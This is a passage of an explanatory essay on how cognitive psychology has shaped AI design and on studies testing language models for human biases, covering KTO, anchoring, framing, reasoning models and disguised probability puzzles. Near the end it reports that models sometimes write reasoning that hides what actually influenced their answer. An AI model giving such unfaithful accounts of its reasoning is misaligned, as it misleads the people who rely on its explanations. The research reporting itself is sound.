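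*Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* gives ACT-R as an example of how programming improves psychological theories by forcing researchers to define terms like "procedural memory" exactly. Anderson's group used its models in tutoring software, which compares each step a pupil takes in an algebra problem with those the model would take. In a large randomised trial published in 2014, the software made no measurable difference in the first year, but in the second it moved a typical high-school pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

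The architectures were useful, and much of their use was in explaining how people think and teaching them. As a route to general AI, they stalled for much the same reason as GPS. Soar could learn shortcuts through knowledge it already had, but people had to supply most of that knowledge, and neither system could get it from raw pictures or millions of documents.

### What builders took from the brain

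The convolutional neural network, which transformed image recognition, is the clearest borrowing from neuroscience. From 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the scene, while others respond to the same edge over a slightly wider area. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers of units modelled on these two types of cell. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a related network to read handwritten digits in 1989, and a much larger one won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

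Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Minds and Machines*, compare convolutional networks with the brain's hierarchy, since the lower layers pick out simple features and the higher ones more abstract patterns. The designers departed from biology where it helped. A convolutional network applies the same detector at every position in the image, which brains can't do, and this greatly reduces the number of connections it has to learn. A detector that covers a 5 × 5 patch has 25 connections to learn, however large the image, whereas one connected to a whole 200 × 200 image has 40,000.

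Attention, the central mechanism in today's language models, is a less clear case. Mao and colleagues list it among the techniques that cognitive theories inspired, but they also explain that engineers introduced it to help translation programs with long sentences. It lets a network weigh some words more heavily than others, which is a little like human attention, but the engineers didn't need any particular finding about people to invent it.

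Experience replay has a similar history. A program that learns by trial and error stores its past experiences and keeps learning from random samples of them, so it doesn't overreact to the most recent ones. DeepMind used this in a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games. When the researchers turned replay off, the system's score in Breakout fell from about 317 to 10. They described the mechanism as biologically inspired, and rats do seem to replay recent experiences during sleep. But Long-Ji Lin had published the technique in 1992, as a way to learn more from each experience, before the best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats appeared in 1994. Neuroscience may have encouraged DeepMind to use replay, but the algorithm didn't come from it.

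For temporal-difference learning, a method of learning to predict rewards, the influence ran first from psychology to AI and then from AI to neuroscience. Richard Sutton, who had studied psychology, and Andrew Barto developed it around 1980 partly as a model of conditioning, the kind of learning in which Pavlov's dogs came to expect food when they heard a signal. The learner compares each prediction with the next one:

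δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the reward the learner expects from its current situation, r is the reward it gets now, V(s′) is the reward it expects from the next situation, and γ discounts later rewards. If δ is positive, things are going better than expected and the learner raises V(s). Suppose a bell always comes just before food worth 1. At first the food is a surprise, so δ is 1 when it arrives. After enough trials the bell predicts the food, so the surprise comes at the bell instead. δ is then 0 when the food arrives and −1 if it doesn't.

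In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz found that monkeys' dopamine-releasing cells first responded to unexpected juice, then to the signal that predicted it, and went quiet when the predicted juice didn't come. Peter Dayan, Read Montague and others recognised δ, the prediction error in temporal-difference learning, in the recordings, and the algorithm became a leading theory of what dopamine does. Arthur Samuel's draughts-playing program had used a similar idea in the 1950s, so research on conditioning wasn't the algorithm's only source. Still, research on learning in animals and people contributed to a method that AI developers continue to use.

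### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton later wrote the best-known argument against modelling AI on human thought, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He claimed that seventy years of AI research favour general methods that make use of ever more computing power. In his account, researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first and satisfies them, but progress levels off, and then others get better results with simpler methods and more computing power. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can use unlimited computation.

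Herbert Simon studied how chess masters think and predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by examining around 200 million positions a second. According to Gigerenzer, Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, told an interviewer that it worked through "sheer speed of calculation" and wasn't an attempt to emulate human thought. But chess experts had tuned the way Deep Blue evaluated positions, so human knowledge played some part.

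The evidence from Go is cleaner because DeepMind trained versions of its program with and without human examples. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 first learned from games between people. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days of training, it beat the earlier version 100 games to 0.

Sutton's other major case was speech recognition. The US defence research agency sponsored a competition in the 1970s in which many entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods that relied on more computation did better, and they came to dominate the field over the following decades. Deep learning then replaced much of the remaining hand-built knowledge.

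The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same month in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that these systems still relied on human ingenuity. Researchers designed convolutional networks so that they wouldn't have to learn separately that a cat on the left of a picture is still a cat on the right, and people still choose each network's structure and prepare its data. He also objected that very large computations use enormous amounts of energy.

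A second reply is that the general methods were themselves modelled on humans or animals. Neural networks began as simplified models of brain cells, Sutton's own learning algorithm came partly from work on conditioning, and heuristic search owes a lot to Newell and Simon. This is true, but it doesn't contradict Sutton, who objected to building in what people have discovered and wanted machines that could make discoveries as people do. If the universal learning hypothesis is right, the brain is an example of his lesson. He does give builders reason to doubt the value of findings about the content of human thought, such as how a chess master evaluates a position.

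The cases may also be unrepresentative, because chess and Go have fixed rules and a computer can generate as many games as are needed. Gigerenzer, who defends heuristics for uncertain situations, accepts that complex algorithms do better in stable ones like these. Language models don't fit neatly with either his view or Sutton's. Open-ended conversation is a very ill-defined task, yet these models handle it with billions of learned numbers and few heuristics from psychology. But they learned from text that people wrote, and for that reason Sutton doubted in a 2025 interview that they were a good example of his lesson. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

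### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) put research on human biases directly into a method for training AI, although such research should be of little use there if Sutton is right. Developers usually finish training a language model with human feedback. A popular technique, direct preference optimization (DPO), shows the model pairs of responses and makes the one people preferred more likely relative to the other. Pairs are expensive to collect, but a company can easily get a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response. The researchers designed their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, to learn from these single verdicts.

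They started from prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people choose between risky options. Its value function describes how good or bad an outcome z feels compared with a reference point z₀:

v(z) = (z − z₀)^α if z ≥ z₀

v(z) = −λ(z₀ − z)^α if z < z₀

In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments the median α was 0.88, so each extra dollar matters a little less than the last. The median λ was 2.25, so losses matter more than twice as much as gains. Winning $100 has a value of about 58 and losing $100 has a value of about −129, which is why most people refuse to bet $100 on a coin toss.

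In KTO the outcome is a change in probability instead of money. For a prompt x and response y, the method compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before this stage, π_ref:

r = log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) if people liked the response

v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) if they disliked it

The training loss is the average of λ_D − v over the liked responses and λ_U − v over the disliked ones. σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and β sets how quickly it flattens. The reference point z₀ is the average r over all the replies the model might give, and the program estimates it roughly by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts. If the model makes a good response likelier just by drifting away from the old model in general, z₀ rises too and the loss doesn't improve, so the model has to learn what was good about that response.

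KTO did well. Without a preliminary round of training on example answers, it beat DPO on Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, although the difference at 13 billion wasn't statistically significant, and on the Pythia models there was no significant difference at any size. A Llama model still did better with KTO than with DPO after the researchers threw away 90% of the liked responses. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Zephyr on the same dataset in several ways and tested it on school mathematics and a set of hard reasoning tasks:

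| Training method | Mathematics (%) | Hard reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO, no reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, curve that flattens only for gains, as in DPO | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, straight line instead of a curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO, disliked responses count double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, liked responses count double | 43.0 | 45.3 |

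KTO's simpler data format makes it easy to use, but that can't explain why KTO beat DPO here, since both learned from the same responses. Something in KTO's formula helped, and it may or may not have come from human psychology.

Loss aversion, the best-known part of prospect theory, apparently didn't help. By default, KTO gives liked and disliked responses equal weight. Counting disliked responses double, the setting closest to the human figure of 2.25, lowered both scores in the table but slightly raised a third, for programming. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving liked responses equal or slightly greater total weight, except in tasks such as avoiding toxic language.

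The shape of the curve mattered much more, but KTO doesn't use the human curve. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced Tversky and Kahneman's formula with σ because the original made training unstable. The human curve flattens slowly, and at a gain of $100 it is still 58% as steep as at $1. Five units from its centre, σ is less than 3% as steep as at the centre. KTO therefore almost ignores responses whose r is already extreme, many of which may be mislabelled. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this resistance to bad labels is one reason for KTO's success.

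The reference point does have a counterpart in people, and removing it cost about four points on each test. But engineers can also arrive at one without any psychology. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treated thumbs-up and thumbs-down as an ordinary classification problem. They proved that

−log σ(r₁ − r₂) < −log σ(r₁) − log σ(−r₂)

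where r₁ is the reward for a liked response and r₂ the reward for a disliked one. The left side is the loss in DPO, which needs a pair. The right side is the loss of a classifier that looks at one response at a time, so training the classifier also pushes down a ceiling on DPO's loss. For r₁ = 2 and r₂ = −1 the two sides are about 0.05 and 0.44, which leaves a sizeable gap. Jung and colleagues narrowed it by subtracting the midpoint between the average rewards for liked and disliked responses, and this correction does much the same job as KTO's reference point. With it, their method performed about as well as DPO and KTO on paired data. On one of their datasets, KTO improved the model only about half as much as DPO did.

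How much any of this matters depends on the size of the model. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained models from one family with the same code and changed only the method. On school mathematics, KTO scored 51.2% and DPO 49.1% with 1.5 billion parameters, but with 7 billion, KTO scored 80.2% and DPO 83.9%. None of the DPO variants Li tested, including KTO, was significantly better than the original. Li estimates that changing the formula typically changes the score by about 1 percentage point, while changing the size of the model changes it by about 50, as Sutton would expect. The comparison may be a little unfair to KTO, since its designers expected DPO to do better on clean data and people disagree less about the answers to mathematics problems.

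A follow-up, *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), uses another part of prospect theory, the tendency to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn better from responses they have just produced than from a fixed collection because fresh responses are closer to what people believe the model is likely to say. They changed several training methods to imitate the human distortion, mainly by ignoring words whose probability had shifted too far and by regularly updating the frozen copy of the model. With a suitable fixed collection, the changed methods did as well as training on fresh responses, which had won against a strong rival model 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as the unchanged methods did with a fixed collection. But they assumed, without measuring it, that people misjudge the probability of text as they misjudge the probability of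 winning money. The method's success only weakly supports that assumption.

Prospect theory was useful to Ethayarajh and colleagues because it led them to ask what a response should be better than, and the answer improved training. The measured facts about people contributed much less, and the researchers say that people almost certainly don't value text in the way they value money.

### One data point against Google

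The other direct use of bias research comes from Gigerenzer's group. Gigerenzer disputes the common view among psychologists that people's tendency to give recent events more weight than older ones is a bias. In his example, a parent is choosing whether to let a child swim in a river or climb trees. Of the many children who have done both, a dozen had fallen out of trees and only one had had an accident in the river until yesterday, when a crocodile ate a neighbour's child there. Adding this accident to the river's total would still leave the trees looking more dangerous, which would be the wrong conclusion because the river has probably changed.

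Flu can also change. Google Flu Trends used people's Google searches to estimate how many visits to American doctors were for flu. Google's engineers tested 50 million search terms and kept 45. The system had learned that flu peaks in winter, so it missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. The engineers expanded the list to about 160 terms, and the system then overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. Google shut it down in 2015.

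In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that uses a single number. The rule predicts that the share of doctor visits for flu this week will be the same as last week. From March 2007 to August 2015, its average error was 0.20 percentage points, against 0.38 for Google. Relative to the true figure, the average error was 9% for the rule and 20% for Google.

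This comparison used the final official figures, which forecasters didn't have at the time. With the figures available when the forecasts were due, the rule's error rises to 0.27 points, or 13%, and Google's is 0.42 points, or 20%, so the rule is still more accurate, but by a smaller margin. A simple regression on the previous week's figure was about as accurate as the rule on the final figures and slightly more accurate on the early ones.

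It is hard to say how much credit psychology deserves. Katsikopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is a form of naive forecasting, which forecasters have long used as a minimum standard for more complicated methods, so a statistician who had never heard of the recency effect would have tried it. The search data also helped. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports that adding Google's estimates to past flu levels reduced errors by 16% to 53%. Google's mistake was partly to leave out last week's official figure. In one comparison that Gigerenzer cites, nothing beat the rule one or two weeks ahead, but a neural network was best at three to four weeks.

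A better example is a rule for predicting which customers will come back, because it came from managers who make such predictions in their work. Managers at an airline and a clothing company assumed that customers who hadn't bought anything for nine months were gone. According to Katsikopoulos and colleagues, the rule was wrong about 23% of the airline's customers and 17% of the clothing company's, while a standard statistical model was wrong about 27% and 25%. The two were equally accurate for an online CD shop. So copying a human shortcut can work when there are few data, or when old data are a poor guide. But these are narrow forecasting problems, and nobody has built a general AI out of such rules.

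### A forecast from 2014 and what happened

For a survey published in 2014, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, meaning machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The 170 respondents could choose more than one approach. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%. Integrated cognitive architectures (the family that includes Soar and ACT-R) and algorithms from computational neuroscience each got 42.0%. Artificial neural networks got 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%.

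The leading systems of 2026 combine the last three. Their developers train a large neural network to predict text, train it further on examples of good responses, and then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people prefer or that pass a program's check. The experts didn't dismiss any of these methods, and the differences in the poll are small. "Cognitive science" is also vague enough to include the research on conditioning behind reinforcement learning. The experts' clearest miss is cognitive architectures, which have contributed almost nothing to how developers train these networks, though some researchers use ideas from Soar to organise the software around a language model, such as its long-term memory and the loop in which it chooses its next action.

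Like Newell and Simon's volunteers, today's reasoning models spell out their steps as they work. But while Newell and Simon wrote a program from the transcripts, today's developers reward the model when it reaches a correct answer and mostly leave it to find steps that help. Li cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, as proof that reinforcement learning alone can produce sophisticated reasoning. Experiments can determine whether such reasoning also makes a model less biased.

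### The case for matching human reasoning on purpose

Designers also have reasons other than performance to model AI on human thought. In *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that many people will hand over important decisions only to an AI that reasons as they would with enough time and information, and that explains its reasoning truthfully. They call this cognitive alignment. They argue that developers should be able to provide it to people who want it, not that it is always best.

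In one survey, 150 Americans were asked to choose between three imaginary AIs that were equally accurate. One couldn't explain its decisions, one explained them accurately but reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and one reasoned like "a thoughtful, informed person". A statistically significant majority chose the humanlike AI in 5 of 16 areas, including moral dilemmas, bail decisions and military targeting. For predicting the weather or scheduling meetings, people were much more likely to have no preference. The descriptions probably influenced the answers, since few people would choose reasoning that "can feel unfamiliar or foreign" over a thoughtful person's when both are equally accurate.

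Current methods don't provide what these people asked for. A language model's written reasoning often doesn't match the computation that produced its answer. Models that are easy to inspect may still reason in the wrong way. For example, researchers who model how people would allocate kidneys often assume that people add up a weighted score for each patient, but in interviews many described rules with cut-offs, such as giving age no weight until it passes some limit. Keswani and colleagues suggest asking people to explain each choice and then letting them correct the model directly. When their explanations conflict with their choices, the system would show them the conflict and let them decide which they endorse. They could then remove their own biases before the system copied them.

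The main objection is that such an AI would be less accurate. Keswani and colleagues reply that in principle it need not be, that early attempts haven't always lost accuracy, and that people's explanations could reduce the amount of data a model needs. This is plausible if the aim is to predict what a particular doctor would decide, because a model with the same structure as the doctor's reasoning should learn from fewer examples. It is much less plausible if the aim is to predict which patient will live longest with the kidney, because a model that has to reason like a doctor can miss patterns that doctors don't know about, and with enough data an unrestricted model should do at least as well. The survey held accuracy equal, so it doesn't show how many additional deaths people would accept in exchange for reasoning they recognise.

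## Tests of human biases in language models

To test a language model for a human bias, researchers usually give it two versions of a question that differ only in something that shouldn't affect the answer. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested anchoring this way in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. In one case, they told the model to imagine it was a marketing manager setting a budget to promote a new service. The control version asked which level it would choose and offered eleven answers, from 0% to 100%. The treatment version first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 87%, a number a program had generated. The model got each version in a separate conversation, so it couldn't remember one while answering the other, as a person could.

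A model's answer can vary from one attempt to the next, so it helps to ask many times and average. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, then calculates a score:

s = k × (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

Here μ_T and μ_C are the average positions of the chosen options in the treatment and control versions, and n is the number of options. The sign k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the answers moved in the same direction as people's do. If the control answers average option 5 (40%) and the treatment answers average option 7 (60%), the score is 2/10, or +0.2. A score of 0 means that the irrelevant number made no difference. A negative score means that it moved the answers in the opposite direction from people's.

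### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

The first studies mostly gave models the kinds of problems that psychologists give people. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) found that GPT-3 did as well as people or better on problems presented as short stories. It also beat people at a game of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. But small changes to the stories caused it to make serious mistakes, and it failed at causal reasoning. A model might behave this way if its training text included the famous problems but it had not learned how to solve them.

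*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) therefore used new questions modelled on the cognitive reflection test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. For example, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. Many people say the camera costs $0.40, but then the potato would cost $1.40 and the total would be $1.80. The camera actually costs $0.20 and the potato costs $1.20.

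They gave 150 of these questions to OpenAI's models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, and a few to each of 455 people:

| | Correct (%) | Tempting wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 55 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96 | 0 |

The smallest models rarely gave the tempting wrong answer, but only because they often couldn't parse the question. GPT-1, for example, answered one question with "a lot". As the models grew, they parsed the questions better and made this error more often, until late versions of GPT-3 made it more often than people. The error almost disappeared in the models that followed.

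The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning, so dual-process theory offers an obvious explanation. Hagendorff and colleagues tested it by changing whether models wrote out their steps. When they told the older GPT-3 model to use algebra, its tempting wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%, but only 28% of its answers were correct because many were wrong in new ways. When they told ChatGPT-4 to answer without explaining, it still got 88% right, so it mostly didn't need to write out the steps.

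Practice also raised the older model's score on price questions like the one about the potato, from 0% to about 78% after 30 solved examples. This fits Cannell's view that many human biases persist for lack of learning.

### Thirty biases in twenty models

The cognitive reflection test covers only one kind of mistake. To test for many more, Malberg and colleagues took 30 biases that come up often in management research and wrote a pair of templates for each. GPT-4o filled in the details for 200 business situations. With five variations for each bias in each situation, this made 30,000 tests, which they gave to 20 models.

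Every model was biased on at least some of the tests, and most biases were in the same direction as people's. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average score was 0.41 for framing (being swayed by how someone describes a choice), 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for loss aversion. People tend to stick with the status quo, and investors tend to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost it, but the models were strongly biased in the opposite direction on both.

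Larger or more capable models were not clearly less biased. The smallest model, a Llama with a billion parameters, had one of the lowest average bias scores, but it failed to choose any option in a third of its tests. A low bias score can therefore mean that a model hasn't understood the question, as it did with the early GPT models.

For *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) wrote 220 situations with psychologists and collected 2.8 million responses from 45 models. The models' answers matched a human bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Random answers would sometimes match one too, so the lower figures may reflect very little bias.

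### Where the biases come from

A model's biases could come from pretraining, when it learns to predict text, or from later training on instructions. In 2024, Itzhak and others found that models often became more biased after instruction training, so the instruction data seemed to be the cause.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether a model's biases come more from its pretraining or its instruction data. They took two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, and trained each separately on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated every combination three times with different random settings and measured 32 biases in each resulting model. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, which suggests that the biases come more from pretraining.

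They measured this with a silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are perfectly separate and about 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.104 when the models were grouped by pretraining and 0.028 when they were grouped by instruction data. So pretraining mattered more, but neither grouping was close to separating the models cleanly. The same pattern appeared in models that other people had trained from Llama 2 and Mistral.

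The later stage also matters. One of their tests measures belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Before instruction training, neither model had much of it (OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03). Afterwards, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the data, most versions of each model were still biased in the same direction. It seems that pretraining set the direction of the bias and later training made it stronger.

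OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, which could explain some of what the study attributes to pretraining data. Both models are small, and neither went through the long reinforcement learning that developers now use to teach reasoning. The results are therefore better evidence about where a bias starts than about whether today's training can remove it.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, gave models pairs of prompts, one encouraging and one discouraging the use of a mental shortcut, and recorded the networks' internal activity. A simple classifier used that activity to identify which prompt the model had received, with 97.8% accuracy. But the two prompts also differed in wording, and the classifier may have relied on those differences.

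The stronger evidence is that biased responses fell by 26–32% when the researchers shifted the models' internal activity away from the pattern linked to bias. Llama's other abilities barely changed, but Qwen's scores on other tests fell by up to 19 percentage points when the researchers targeted biases of judgment such as anchoring. Prompts that warned against shortcuts made those biases slightly worse, but greatly reduced the models' tendency to choose whichever option came first.

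### Does more reasoning reduce bias?

If a bias comes from fast, intuitive thought, a reasoning model should be less biased than an ordinary one, and it should improve when it reasons for longer. Resource-rational analysis makes a similar prediction about anchoring, because more computation should allow more adjustment away from the anchor. Kraishan tested this on seven models from four families:

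- Claude Haiku 4.5, in a reasoning and an ordinary version
- GPT-5.1, with reasoning on or off
- DeepSeek-R1, which reasons, and DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't
- Qwen3, in a reasoning and an ordinary version

Kraishan drew 30 tests from Malberg and colleagues' collection, five for each of six biases. Where possible, the reasoning models ran with no reasoning and with reasoning limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. Each model answered every version of every question ten times at each setting, for a total of 12,350 calls.

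The reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts without reasoning. The average absolute bias score was 0.299 for GPT-5.1 with reasoning and 0.243 without, and 0.275 for DeepSeek-R1 against 0.249 for DeepSeek-V3. Across all four model families, the reasoning models scored 0.031 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to +0.074, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the size of the bias in any model.

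But the models didn't reason for very long. Claude averaged only 620 tokens when it was allowed 8,192. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at all three limits, because the service that passed on the requests converted all three limits to the same level of effort. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit, and averaged roughly 1,300 to 1,600 tokens whatever the limit was. The study is a reasonable comparison of no reasoning with a little, but it provides almost no evidence about what happens when a model works on a question for an hour.

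The results for the six biases were more surprising. In the table, d is the average score divided by the spread of scores across models and reasoning settings. The p-values are from tests of whether the average differs from zero across the five questions, corrected for testing six biases.

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | +1.89 | 0.037 |
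| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | −2.35 | 0.010 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | −0.68 | 0.197 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | −0.65 | 0.227 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | −0.88 | 0.256 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | −0.42 | 0.256 |

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing project because of what one has already put in. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Availability means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

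Only anchoring affected the models in the same direction as it affects people. Its average score of 0.163 means that the anchor moved answers by about 16 percentage points on a scale from 0% to 100%. The results for framing, escalation, confirmation bias and loss aversion went in the opposite direction in all seven models, but with five questions per bias, only the framing result is statistically significant. Kraishan suggests that developers may have trained newer models so heavily to answer rationally that the models now overcorrect.

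The reversals warrant caution. Malberg and colleagues found clearly positive scores for framing and loss aversion with tests from the same collection. A reversed framing effect would also be strange. For example, a model could rate a medical treatment higher when the description gives a 10% death rate than when it gives a 90% survival rate. Kraishan notes that the newer study used later models, fewer questions and averages of ten answers, and that any of these could explain the difference.

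The published formulas suggest that a sign error may also explain the results. Malberg and colleagues' usual formula subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer and multiplies the result by k. Kraishan's formula takes k from their collection but subtracts the control answer from the treatment answer. If Kraishan's program follows that formula exactly, it reverses the sign of the score on every test that Malberg and colleagues scored in the usual way. Anchoring scores might be unaffected, because Malberg and colleagues also have a longer formula that measures how far each answer is from a reference value, such as an anchor. Such an error would produce much the same pattern in every model. Kraishan says that positive scores always mean the human direction, so the program may well correct for the difference. Rescoring the same answers with the original formula would show whether it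 does. The comparison between reasoning and ordinary models would not change, because it ignores the sign.

Kraishan also tried telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring on all five questions and in five of the seven models, but only by 0.015 on average, or about a tenth of the anchoring effect. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The instruction is easy to add, so it is worth testing on more questions, but even if the reduction is real, most of the anchoring remains.

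The anchoring result may reflect a reasonable inference rather than a bias. Unlike the people who watched the wheel of fortune, the models had no sign that their number was arbitrary, and a question about spending more than 87% of a budget is plausibly evidence of what is normal. If so, more reasoning wouldn't remove the effect, because the models would have no reason to ignore the number. A better test would be to tell the models that the number was random and check whether it still affected their answers.

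### Classic puzzles in disguise

Avena, Bet and Busoni reported in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (June 2026) that the latest commercial models no longer made the mistakes that earlier studies had found on the classic tests. This doesn't contradict Kraishan, because the classic tests mostly have answers that a model can work out or remember, while no calculation can determine how much a marketing manager should spend.

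Avena and colleagues suspected that the models were relying partly on memory. They tested models from eight companies, each with and without reasoning, on 50 textbook probability problems and 20 counterintuitive ones. The models averaged 96% on the textbook problems and 59% on the counterintuitive ones, where the best model, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, scored 84%. Most models were nearly perfect on famous paradoxes, but performance fell by more than 20% on average when the researchers kept the mathematics and changed the story.

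One of their problems also changes the mathematics. In the original Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it. Switching to the remaining door wins the car two times out of three. In the altered version, two doors hide sheep and the third hides a car, but the contestant wants one particular sheep, and the host can't tell the two sheep apart. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens one of the other doors that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both do, and reveals the sheep the contestant doesn't want.

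If the contestant's door hides the special sheep, the host is certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host reveals the ordinary sheep only half the time. If it hides the ordinary sheep, the host can't reveal that sheep at all. The chance that the contestant already has the special sheep is therefore

(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

so the contestant should stay. Several models gave the famous answer and switched. People who know the original problem might well do the same, but for someone testing a model the lesson is that a correct answer to a famous question shows very little.

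Reasoning helped with the counterintuitive problems, unlike in Kraishan's study. This makes sense if reasoning mainly helps a model find answers it can check along the way. But reasoning did not clearly protect models when the prompt included a wrong opinion about the answer. Adding a typical human mistake to the prompt lowered performance by 11%, and adding another model's wrong solution lowered it by 34%. These suggestions pulled the models towards a particular answer, as an anchor does.

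Avena and colleagues' test shows that models can look less biased on familiar questions than they are on new ones. They also conclude that current models aren't yet genuine probabilistic reasoners, but that is too strong a conclusion to draw from 20 puzzles, particularly as the best model solved most of them. The test was also imperfect because some of the stronger models recognised the original puzzles despite the disguise.

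### What the models may have read

Tversky and Kahneman's experiments are described in many textbooks, articles and blog posts, so a model's training data probably includes them many times. This is called training-data contamination, and it can distort a test in either direction. A model trained on explanations of the Linda problem may give the correct answer without being any better at probability. If it has also learned that most people get the problem wrong, it may repeat the error when prompted to answer as a typical person would.

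New questions reduce the problem, but they don't remove it if they follow an old pattern. They also stop being new once they are published, because they can end up in training data. Malberg and colleagues put their 30,000 tests online and asked people not to train models on them, but nobody can enforce that request.

Contamination also matters to researchers who want to use models in place of human volunteers. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, a 2025 critique, accepts that models often answer as people do, but argues that they can't simulate people in situations too far from their training data. A simulation would be most useful in those situations, because researchers don't yet know how people will respond.

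### The same error from different causes

Even when contamination isn't the reason a model anchors, the model and a person may anchor for different reasons. The person may start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. The model may have learned from ordinary text that when a question mentions a number, the answer is usually near it. Their answers would look alike in the paired test, but more time might help only the person.

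In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (*Current Directions in Psychological Science*, 2026), van Rooij and Guest warn psychologists against treating AI systems as artificial participants. They give the example of a digital clock and one with hands, which show the same time but work in completely different ways. They also compare language models to tide tables, which sailors used to predict the tides long before anyone could explain them.

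They think psychology was vulnerable to this mistake because it already had a habit of "effects hunting". Researchers would give people a task, find a difference between two conditions and publish it without a theory of the underlying ability. Language models make this very easy. Malberg and colleagues spent less than $800 running models for their whole project, including the 30,000 tests. Without a theory of why models answer as they do, however, researchers can't use results on 30 biases to predict the result on another.

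Van Rooij and Guest go further and say that AI systems can't reliably approximate human behaviour. They base this claim on the Dr. Ingenia proof, which has the gap that Guerzhoy found. The argument about clocks doesn't depend on the proof, because even a model that matched people perfectly in every experiment could work differently inside.

This objection matters a lot to a psychologist who wants to explain human thought. It matters less to an engineer who only wants to know whether an irrelevant number will sway a model, because the test measures that directly. But it matters again if the engineer wants to correct the bias with a remedy that works on people, since the remedy may act on a cause that the model doesn't have.

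Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, are more hopeful about using models to study people. Psychologists often design an experiment so that two theories predict different results in one condition. A model can match people well on average and still fail in that condition, so Shah and colleagues recommend checking it first. They also recommend comparing several models, or changing one part of a model at a time, to find out what produces the match.

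Shah and colleagues are cautious about treating the length of a model's written reasoning as a measure of mental effort. Models sometimes settle on an answer before they write their reasoning, then write a justification that leaves out what influenced them. This may partly explain why longer reasoning didn't reduce bias in Kraishan's study, though that study didn't examine what the models wrote.

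### Matching people more carefully

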